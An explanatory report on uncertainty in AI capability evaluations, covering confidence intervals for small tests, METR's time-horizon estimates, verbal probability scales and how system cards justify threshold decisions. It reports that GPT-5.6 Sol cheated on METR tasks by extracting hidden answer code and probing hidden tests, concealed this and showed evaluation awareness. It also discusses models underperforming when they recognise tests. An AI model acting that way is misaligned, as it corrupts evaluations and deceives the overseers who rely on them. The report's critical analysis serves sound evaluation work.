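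*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when two models' intervals don't overlap. That rule would miss the difference in Miller's example. It is cautious when used to announce a record score, but risky when a developer uses it to argue that a new model is no more dangerous than the last, because it can miss a real increase. The developer needs an interval for the difference whose upper end is small enough to be harmless. An interval from −1 to +7 points includes zero, but is also consistent with a substantial increase.

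### Why the textbook formula fails on small tests

Miller's formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations follows a bell curve. The formula works well for tests with thousands of questions, but tests of dangerous or advanced abilities are often much smaller because experts have to write and check each task.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 tests with between 3 and 100 questions. They chose the true success rates, so they could check how often 95% confidence intervals contained them. Even with 100 questions, the textbook intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which testers make by repeatedly resampling their data, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

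The textbook formula is at its worst near 0% and 100%, where many safety results lie. The table compares four ways of calculating a 95% interval, including for the filter in the earlier example that blocked 97 of 100 harmful requests:

| Result | Textbook formula | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, all rates equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 61% |
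| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% |
| 97 of 100 | 94% to 100.3% | 92% to 99% | 91% to 99% | 92% to 99% |

By the textbook formula, 10 failures prove that a model will never succeed, and a filter might block more than 100% of requests. (The Clopper-Pearson figure for 0 of 10 is 31% and not 26% because these intervals allow for error in both directions.)

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval over the Clopper-Pearson interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. For a safety claim, the extra width may be worth accepting, because Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is.

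Their main simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because they drew the true rates from the same prior that it assumes. When they drew the rates differently, the Bayesian method still generally did at least as well as the textbook formula. Clustered standard errors didn't make the textbook formula reliable on small tests. Of the methods they tried on small sets of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage.

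### Repeated runs of several tasks

Agent tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, usually use a few tasks and repeat each several times. Suppose a model attempts 10 tasks five times each and succeeds in 25 of the 50 runs. If runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 36% to 64%. But if the model solved five tasks every time and the other five never, the repeats added no information about how it would do on other tasks of this kind. The test then has effectively 10 observations, and the interval is about 19% to 81%.

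Zero successes in 300 runs can mislead in the same way. If the 300 runs are 30 attempts at each of 10 tasks, the 1% upper bound on the success rate applies to those 10 tasks, and the bound for similar tasks may be closer to 26%.

Miller calculates how much repeating questions reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) when their difficulty is spread evenly from easy to hard. Asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and asking it four times reduces it by half. More repeats can never remove more than two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

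A hierarchical Bayesian model accounts for both sources of variation. It gives each task its own success rate and assumes that these rates come from a shared distribution, which it estimates from all the results. A task with no successes in five runs has an estimated success rate a little above zero, because the other tasks' results pull the estimate towards the average. If the tasks differ greatly, the interval for the overall score is wider.

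Several papers build on this idea. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) also applies it to prompt templates, treating each wording as a task, to estimate how much a score depends on the question's phrasing. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses it to stop testing once the estimates are precise enough. Testers have to choose which results to group together. Broad groups give precise estimates sooner but can hide differences. A precise average over all cyber tasks could hide a model's high success rate on one dangerous type. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses three levels (scenarios, instances of each scenario and repeated samples) and warns that simple averaging is enough to combine the scores but not their uncertainty, especially when there are few instances.

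Statisticians disagree about whether to give any interval for very small samples. The software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15, so it would give no interval for 10 runs. This prevents false precision, but many readers will take "3 of 10" on its own to mean 30%. Adding the interval of 7% to 65% would at least show them how uncertain that estimate is.

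### One model, three time horizons

The scoring rule affected the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than chance did. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. Task length is how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR estimates the time horizon from how often the model succeeds at tasks of different lengths.

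METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to grade it.

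METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is more than six times the upper end of the interval in the top row. That interval accounts for chance but not for the possibility that METR's usual scoring rule is wrong. If METR had published only that row, readers could not have known how much the estimate depended on the rule.

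METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable if the question is whether the model does the work as instructed. This probably understates the model's ability, though, because a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting cheating as success can overstate it, because finding the answer in a hidden file doesn't show that the model could have written the program. Whether the model cheated wouldn't matter to an attacker if the same trick worked on a real target.

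Discarding the attempts assumes that the remaining tasks are representative. Here it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the model's limits. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three time-horizon estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, but it relied mostly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

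### Results at the edge of a test

A test can't measure abilities far beyond its hardest tasks. AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Six successes on six tasks are compatible with a success rate as low as 61% on tasks of that length, and they don't show at what task length the model would start to fail. AISI says this is why the upper error bars for its newest models are so large.

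When a result exceeds the task length that a test can measure reliably, the report should give a lower bound, such as "at least 16 hours" for a test that is reliable only up to 16 hours. A figure such as "43 hours" would come from the shape of the fitted curve, not from tasks of that length. The report should also explain what "at least" means. If the best estimate is 16 hours or more but the interval starts at seven, the data support only "at least seven hours" with high confidence.

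A score of zero needs an upper bound on the success rate. For example, "The model solved none of 20 tasks, so its success rate on such tasks is probably below 14%" is more accurate than "the model cannot do these tasks".

When a result falls within the range a test can measure, an evaluation report can give the interval before the point estimate, so that anyone who quotes only the start of the sentence still includes the uncertainty. METR reported the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max this way, as between 75 and 350 minutes, with a point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes.

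AISI also gives the context needed to interpret a time horizon. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's test set-up and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, has an 80% success rate on tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes. It adds that this result holds only for tasks similar to its own. Without those conditions, readers could easily mistake "16 minutes" for a general measure of hacking skill.

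### Errors that more runs won't reduce

If a test has a systematic fault, running it more times only narrows the interval around the wrong number. For example, the test may be too easy to show differences between good models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. When the test's creators used their harder version, in which a model has to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of troubleshooting.

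Weak elicitation is easier to allow for, because it nearly always makes a model look less capable than it is. AISI deliberately sets a low limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. When AISI removed the limit, success rates became so high that it could no longer calculate time horizons. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit, and all six on every attempt without it.

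*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented model to show how much a score can depend on test conditions. The model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, with an interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. With better supporting software, more computing time and the best of five answers, it scores 63.7%, far outside that interval. Both scores are correct, but a determined attacker with time to retry would get results closer to the second.

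Evaluation awareness can distort results in either direction, because a model that recognises a test might underperform on dangerous tasks or behave better than it would elsewhere. METR observed that Sol reasoned about the test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, thinks developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. If a model recognises the test on every run, the runs will agree with one another and the uncertainty interval will be narrow even if the results are distorted.

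This also makes good behaviour hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's cheating and concealment were easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR has a point, but on this reasoning it is hard to say what result would count as evidence of safety. METR's answer is that outside evaluators would need deeper access to a company's internal systems than they get in a test before release.

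Test conditions can differ from real ones. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Failed tests can be just as hard to generalize from. In April, Mythos did not complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result was little evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The newer checkpoint completed the whole attack in three of 10 attempts.

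Authors can't include most of these errors in an interval because nobody knows how large they are. But authors can state the likely direction of each error, and they can repeat the test under different conditions and publish all the results, as METR did with its scoring rules. The spread between METR's three estimates for Sol was far more informative than extra precision in any one of them would have been.

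### What published reports include

McCaslin and colleagues drew up the STREAM standard with advice from 23 experts. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. To meet the minimum on uncertainty, a report must give a measure such as a 95% confidence interval and name the confidence level. For full credit, it must also state the number of runs. Other criteria cover the number of questions, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and how human experts performed on the same test. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's confirmation instead.

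The criteria cover only how a test is reported, so a developer could earn full marks for clearly describing a poor test, though readers could then see that it was poor.

Reed and colleagues compared three model reports from spring 2025 with this standard: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three included a version of the virology test. Google DeepMind's report gave labelled confidence intervals for it but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no labelled intervals, so none gave readers everything they needed to judge whether the model was clearly better than the experts.

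Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how it compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other sources, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is uneven because the humans took the harder version of the test.

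Sixteen of the 23 criteria in the comparison were met at least partly by at least one report, so the companies could improve a lot by copying one another. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, provided a full account of elicitation, or specified what results would have changed its conclusion about the model's abilities.

Three reports are a very small sample, and Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed. The researchers also helped write the standard they applied, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time, so the 2026 cards may well do better.

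Other projects try to make results comparable across the industry. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a common format that would, for example, list the languages in which developers tested a model. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) had gathered 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models by June 2026. A collection that large makes missing details easier to find, but it can't supply a sample size that was never published.

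Developers can also restrict what outside evaluators publish. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential information and says that it did not change its own conclusions or tone as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

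## What readers understand by "likely", "low risk" and "cannot rule out"

Authors can calculate confidence intervals only for things they have measured. They usually express other judgements, including most judgements of overall risk, in words such as "likely", "low" or "possible". Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have used such words for decades, and researchers in both fields have found that writers and readers often understand them differently.

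### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the report, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planning head and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

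*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) tells this story and proposes a fixed vocabulary in which "probable" means 75%, give or take about 12 points, and four other terms cover the rest of the scale. Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only for important events that might happen but whose odds they couldn't estimate, and never to put an adjective in front of it. "Serious possibility" breaks that rule, because "serious" suggests odds without committing the writer to any.

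Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought he was giving language a false precision. He conceded one point to them, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. He gave up on printing his table in every report.

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which followed Kent's article, reports a survey in which 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers put a percentage on each of 41 expressions. Wark tested whether at least 70% of people answered within 10 points of the most common answer. "Probably" passed, with 90% of analysts within 10 points of 75%. "Possibly" failed, with only 53% within 10 points of the most common answer, 50%. For "serious possibility", only 49% were that close to the most common answer, and the answers had two separate peaks.

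Verbs such as "suggests", "indicates that" and "we believe" failed as well. Someone who writes in an evaluation report that test results "suggest" a model is safe may not notice that readers will take the verb as a statement of probability. The survey was informal, and Wark thought some people who disliked numerical definitions hadn't bothered to reply, so it probably understates opposition to Kent's idea.

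### Official scales

The US intelligence report of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons programmes, which turned out to be badly wrong, used confidence levels without explaining them. According to the National Intelligence University, that report and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require checks on how analysts express uncertainty. The current rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies.

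British analysts use a "probability yardstick", which the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has its own scale, from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The table lines up the nearest equivalents:

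| Term | Kent | US intelligence | UK intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, virtually certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95% to under 100% | 99–100% |
| Very likely, highly likely | No separate term | 80–95% | 80–90% | 90–100% |
| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% | 66–100% |
| About even, realistic possibility | 40–60% | 45–55% | 40% to under 50% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely, probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 25–35% | 0–33% |
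| Very unlikely, highly unlikely | No separate term | 5–20% | 10–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, remote chance, exceptionally unlikely | 2–12% | 1–5% | Above 0% to 5% | 0–1% |

A 15% chance is "very unlikely" to a US analyst but only "unlikely" to an IPCC author. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives NATO's scale, on which "highly likely" means more than 90%, but Britain, a NATO member, uses the phrase for 80% to 90%.

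None of these scales would work for catastrophic risks from AI without more terms for very low probabilities. On the IPCC scale, one chance in 200 and one in ten million are both "exceptionally unlikely", and the US scale has no term for anything below 1%. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case sets its limit for an event with 1,000 or more deaths at one in ten million per year. A yearly risk of one in 200 would be 50,000 times over that limit, and a report could still call it "exceptionally unlikely".

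### Why the IPCC has two scales

The IPCC rates confidence separately from likelihood, on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Confidence depends on how good and how consistent the evidence is, and on how far experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to treat it as a probability, but in AI safety cases "95% confident" means the authors think a claim has a 95% chance of being true.

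The second scale is useful because two estimates can give the same probability but differ in how easily new evidence would change them. The chance of heads in a coin toss is 50%, and everyone knows why. Somebody who has read one document about a company might also put the chance that it will follow its shutdown protocol at 50%. A single interview with a manager could move that estimate to 20% or 80%, but no interview would change the estimate for the coin. The UK government uses its confidence ratings (high, moderate or low) partly to show how easily a judgement could change.

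The IPCC's working groups had sometimes interpreted the two scales inconsistently in its previous assessment. *Annex A* (IPCC, 2017) explains that the revision aimed to separate the scales more clearly. Authors now state a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. When they understand too little for that, they describe the evidence and the level of agreement instead. They also can't use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know", because a reader would take it as a probability of around 50%.

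ODNI bans analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Readers can easily misremember "We have moderate confidence that a serious incident is very unlikely" as meaning that the risk is moderate. Splitting the statement into two sentences prevents this: "A serious incident is very unlikely. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because we tested the model for only four days."

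### Experiments with IPCC sentences

A published scale helps only if readers use it. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested this with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. They read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report, such as one calling it "very likely" that heat waves would become more frequent. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

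One group saw only the sentences. Another could also look at the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The researchers counted an answer as consistent if the reader's whole range fell within the official one:

| Term and official range | Consistent without the definitions | Consistent with the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely (above 90%) | 3% | 6% |
| Likely (above 66%) | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely (below 33%) | 9% | 24% |
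| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 5% | 8% |

This is a strict test, since someone who took "very likely" to mean 85% to 95% would fail it. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" also contained confusing double negatives, because the researchers had reworded them to balance how often each term appeared. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, and readers did as badly with "very likely", where there were no double negatives. Readers' best estimates were also often outside the official range, nearly always because they were too close to 50%.

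Readers understand a probability word better when its numerical range is printed beside it than when the range is in a separate table. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Some participants saw the IPCC's words and could consult its table, while others saw the range in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Including the range in the sentence brought people's estimates closer to the official meanings, helped them tell the terms apart, and made their interpretations more similar across languages.

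Budescu and other colleagues also tried redefining the words to match ordinary usage. They worked out new ranges from how Americans understood the terms, then checked them against answers from Britain and Australia. About 40% of the answers fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most answers still fell outside the new ranges, so better definitions can't replace numbers in the text.

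N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of the IPCC's summaries, saw no need to change its terms. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and that none had "raised any serious objection". But people who misunderstand a word usually don't know it, so they have no reason to object. The State Department planner, for example, discovered that he had misunderstood "serious possibility" only because he happened to ask what it meant.

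Readers' opinions may also affect how they interpret these terms. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that answers in the multinational study were closer to the official meanings in countries more concerned about climate change. Countries differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that concern was the cause. If concern does have this effect, people who are worried about AI and people who aren't might read different probabilities into the same sentence of a system card.

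### What "cannot rule out" means

"We cannot rule out that the model is dangerous" means that the developer doesn't have enough evidence to exclude the danger. It doesn't give a probability. A developer could truthfully say it without having tested the model, or after the model had succeeded at nearly every test of a dangerous ability.

Readers learn little from the phrase "cannot rule out". In the earlier example, a model solved none of 20 network-intrusion tasks, a result compatible with a success rate of up to 14%. The developer could truthfully write either "we found no evidence that the model can break into networks" or "we cannot rule out that the model can break into networks", and the two statements would leave readers with opposite impressions.

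On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model has reached Critical, its highest cyber threshold. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. A model reaches Critical if it can either find unknown security flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working ways to exploit them, all without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

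The wording then changed twice. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company had earlier assessed that Astra "might reach" the level, and added, "We now believe Astra meets" it.

These phrases aren't equivalent. "May" passed Wark's test, and 73% of the analysts put it between 40% and 60%. A reader who understood "may" as they did would have put the chance at about even on 18 August, although OpenAI had given no odds. The most common answer for "might" was also 50%, but it failed the test. Nobody in that survey rated "cannot rule out", and the respondents were officials in the 1960s, so these figures are only a rough guide to how people read OpenAI's posts.

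Journalists changed the meaning too. SiliconANGLE wrote that Astra "may qualify" as Critical. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called OpenAI's statement "a designation", but OpenAI didn't designate Astra as Critical until 25 days later. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI had "determined" on 7 August that the model may have critical capabilities. Dhami (2018) warns that such errors can compound in intelligence work because analysts rely on one another's earlier reports.

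"Cannot rule out" was more useful for OpenAI's own decision about safeguards than for outside readers. A cautious company should strengthen its safeguards as soon as it can't rule out a dangerous ability, without waiting until the ability is probable. OpenAI did this when it tightened security for its more capable models and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. Whether the probability was 20% or 80% made no difference to that decision, but it mattered to a hospital deciding how quickly to fix its software.

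Kent accepted an unmodified "possible" only when the writer couldn't estimate the odds. He might have defended OpenAI's wording, which serves the same purpose, but OpenAI had at least some basis for an estimate, because it cited Astra's strong performance as the reason for its statement. It could have written, for example (the figures are invented): "We think there is a 50% to 80% chance that Astra meets the threshold. Our confidence is low because we have tested it for only a few days."

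Readers could have compared that statement with the result in September. "Cannot rule out" would have been correct whether or not Astra met the threshold, so readers can't use the outcome to assess OpenAI's judgement in August or to conclude that the phrase meant "probably". To find out whether it did, someone would have to collect every case in which a developer used the phrase and count how often the model turned out to have the ability. Kent also warned that readers stop noticing "possible" if analysts apply it to too many unimportant things, and the same could happen to "cannot rule out" if it appeared in every system card.

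ODNI requires analysts to explain why a judgement has changed, and OpenAI's September post did this fairly well. OpenAI reported that Astra had found new flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the computer running it, and that it had gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. The post was less clear about how sure the company was. "We now believe" sounds tentative, and Kent counted "we believe" as a synonym for "probable", or about 75%. Further down, OpenAI wrote without qualification that its investigation had led it to "conclude" that Astra meets the threshold.

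### "Very low" and "low" risk

Risk depends on both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so "low risk" is even more ambiguous than "unlikely". It could describe a 5% chance of a minor data leak or a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe.

When Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, readers could tell from the words alone that the risk had gone up, but not by how much. If "very low" means one in 100,000 per year, "low" could mean one in 10,000 or one in 100. A board that accepts risks of up to one in 1,000 per year would approve the first and reject the second.

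Readers may also bring a meaning from other contexts. According to Q Radio, Britain's terrorism threat levels define "low" as meaning an attack is "highly unlikely". On the UK intelligence yardstick, "highly unlikely" means a probability of 10% to 20%. If the threat levels use the term in that sense, a terrorism threat can be "low" at a probability that almost nobody would call low for an AI catastrophe.

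Budescu's participants interpreted "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than the authors intended. The studies didn't test "very low risk", but readers may well make the same mistake with it, and for rare events the error would be large. A reader who takes "very low" to mean 5% when the authors mean one in 100,000 overestimates the risk by a factor of 5,000. Budescu and colleagues also cite research showing that people interpret the same probability word differently depending on how serious the event is.

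A developer could avoid most of these problems by giving each label a numerical range and naming the harm. For example, it could define "low" as an annual chance between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Steps that increase by a factor of ten or a hundred suit rare events better than a verbal scale whose steps look equal. A separate confidence rating would show how sure the developer is of each label.

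### The case against numbers

The UK government tells its analysts to use words because readers might think a figure such as 55% is more precise than it is. Most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data. *Verbal probabilities* reports that organisations also worry that numbers give an "illusion of rigor". The worry is reasonable, as the managers' precise estimates before the Challenger disaster showed.

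Authors who don't want to give a single figure can give a range instead. British analysts already use "highly likely" to mean 80% to 90%, so printing the range beside the phrase would make the claim no more precise and would save readers from looking it up. A range as wide as 1% to 60% shows readers that the evidence can't settle the question, which a phrase like "some risk" would hide.

Words are still useful because some readers understand them more easily than percentages. Budescu recommends always giving both, and letting authors narrow the standard range when they know more. "Likely (65% to 75%)" is more informative than "likely" with its full official range. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes the research as unanimous in criticising the use of words alone.

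A contributor to The Cipher Brief objects that the US scale is cumbersome, that analysts rarely use it, and that they waste time debating whether something is "likely" or "very likely". This may be true of a quick phone call to an official, but the objection is weaker for a system card that a company spends weeks preparing. Even people who know the official definitions seem to keep using their own. The same contributor writes that analysts are "quite unlikely" to use the scale and explains this as less than 30% of the time, but "unlikely" on the US scale means 20% to 45%.

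Numbers can also reveal disagreements hidden by a shared phrase. Kent's board members all approved "serious possibility", though their private estimates differed by up to 60 percentage points. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down their own assessment before the group discusses it, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. A developer's risk team could do the same and publish the range of estimates. A board would learn much more from "Our eight assessors gave estimates from 5% to 60%" than from an agreed rating of "moderate".

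The hardest objection to answer is that AI developers have no track record to show whether their probabilities are accurate. The usual reply is that they can build one by publishing forecasts and scoring them later. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. OpenAI concluded in September that Astra met the threshold, so a forecast that gave this a 70% chance would score 0.09, and one that gave it 20% would score 0.64. Averaging the scores over many forecasts shows which forecasters are more accurate.

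Forecasts about capabilities suit this method because they can resolve within weeks, and because extra security around a model doesn't change what it can do. Forecasts of harm are harder to score. If a developer predicts a serious incident and then delays the release, it may have been right about the danger even though nothing happens. The developer would have to make the forecast conditional, for example on releasing the model with its current safeguards, and nobody could score that forecast if the release never happened.

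Developers would also be judging their own assessments, since OpenAI both assessed Astra in August and decided in September that it had met the threshold. An outside evaluator could instead decide whether a model has met the threshold. Even then, a good record on capability forecasts would be only weak evidence that the same people can judge the probability of a catastrophe, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to build up a record of predicting them.

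## How system cards and risk reports argue from test results to a decision

OpenAI has promised specific safeguards for models that reach specific levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. When a developer does this, much of the risk argument in a system card is about whether the model has reached a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model before it knew whether the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyber risk.

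### From a threshold to a decision

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and a Critical model could open up new ones. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. According to the *Preparedness Framework*, a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

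OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with rules in California and the European Union, sets out the steps between a test and a decision. A model reaches one of the framework's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. To test for that, OpenAI needs a threat model, meaning an account of who might cause the harm and how. For example, a novice might have the materials but not know why an experiment keeps failing.

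OpenAI can't let novices build a weapon to see whether the model helps, so it uses a proxy, such as questions about faulty laboratory procedures. Before the test, it decides what score would indicate that the model may have reached the threshold. Experts then consider the score alongside other evidence, such as specialists' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, and make what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". Finally, the company decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable.

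A reader can't work out the decision just by comparing the score with the cut-off, because the experts can depart from that result in either direction. A good system card would say whether they did, and why.

Comparing each model with the tools available in 2021 also means that small improvements add up toward the threshold. If OpenAI used today's tools as the baseline, they would include the previous model, and ten small improvements could amount to a large one without any single model crossing the threshold.

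### What a test can rule out

OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't establish that it has. These screening tests are easier than the real task. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen should also be able to pass an exam on laboratory methods, so a model that fails the exam probably can't guide the novice. But a model that passes may know only what is in textbooks. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, passing the network-intrusion test was much stronger evidence than failing it because the test required the model to do the task in question.

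OpenAI also treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, because people may find better ways to use it later. A low score therefore doesn't show that the model's real ability is below the cut-off unless the developer can also argue that better elicitation wouldn't lift the score past it.

McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical model shows how that side-claim can fail. If the cut-off were 60%, the model's standard score of 47.3% would seem to leave a comfortable margin of 12.7 points, but better test conditions raised the score by 16.4 points, to 63.7%. OpenAI says it includes safety margins when deciding whether to accept a risk. Readers need to know how large the margin is and why the developer thinks it is large enough.

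OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. This precaution can be worthwhile even if the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold. Suppose extra safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if it has. They are worth their cost if the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1%.

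Readers can mistake a precaution for a finding, as Axios did with OpenAI's August statement about Astra, or dismiss a real finding as just another precaution.

### The argument for Claude Opus 5

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it "treats" the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern making known chemical or biological weapons. The word "treats" suggests a precaution. For automated AI research, Anthropic instead makes a claim about the model, writing that the model "does not cross" the threshold.

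Anthropic's conclusion about alignment risk (the risk from misalignment) is the easiest to rebuild as a tree, because the card's summary gives the reasons and links them to the conclusion with "therefore". The comparison is with Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model.

| Claim | In the summary | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 poses very low alignment risk | Stated | All the claims below |
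| Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5 | Stated | Capability tests, and a judgement about how to weigh them |
| Fable 5 poses very low alignment risk | Stated | An earlier assessment that still holds |
| Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties | Stated | Tests of behaviour, and a judgement about what is concerning |
| The covert abilities seen in Opus 5 don't reduce confidence compared with earlier models | Stated | Tests of those abilities, and a judgement about what they imply |
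| The tests would have revealed a serious new problem | Implied | Evidence about elicitation and evaluation awareness |
| People will use Opus 5 in ways that are no riskier overall | Implied | Information about access, safeguards and scale |
| A model that meets all these conditions is about as safe as Fable 5 | Implied | Judgement |

The conclusion depends on every claim in the table. For example, a model that is no more capable than Fable 5 "overall" could still be better at hiding its actions from monitors. The comparison would then give little reassurance, which is presumably why Anthropic adds a claim about covert abilities. But that claim covers only the abilities that testers observed, and a model that recognised the tests and underperformed would have abilities they did not observe.

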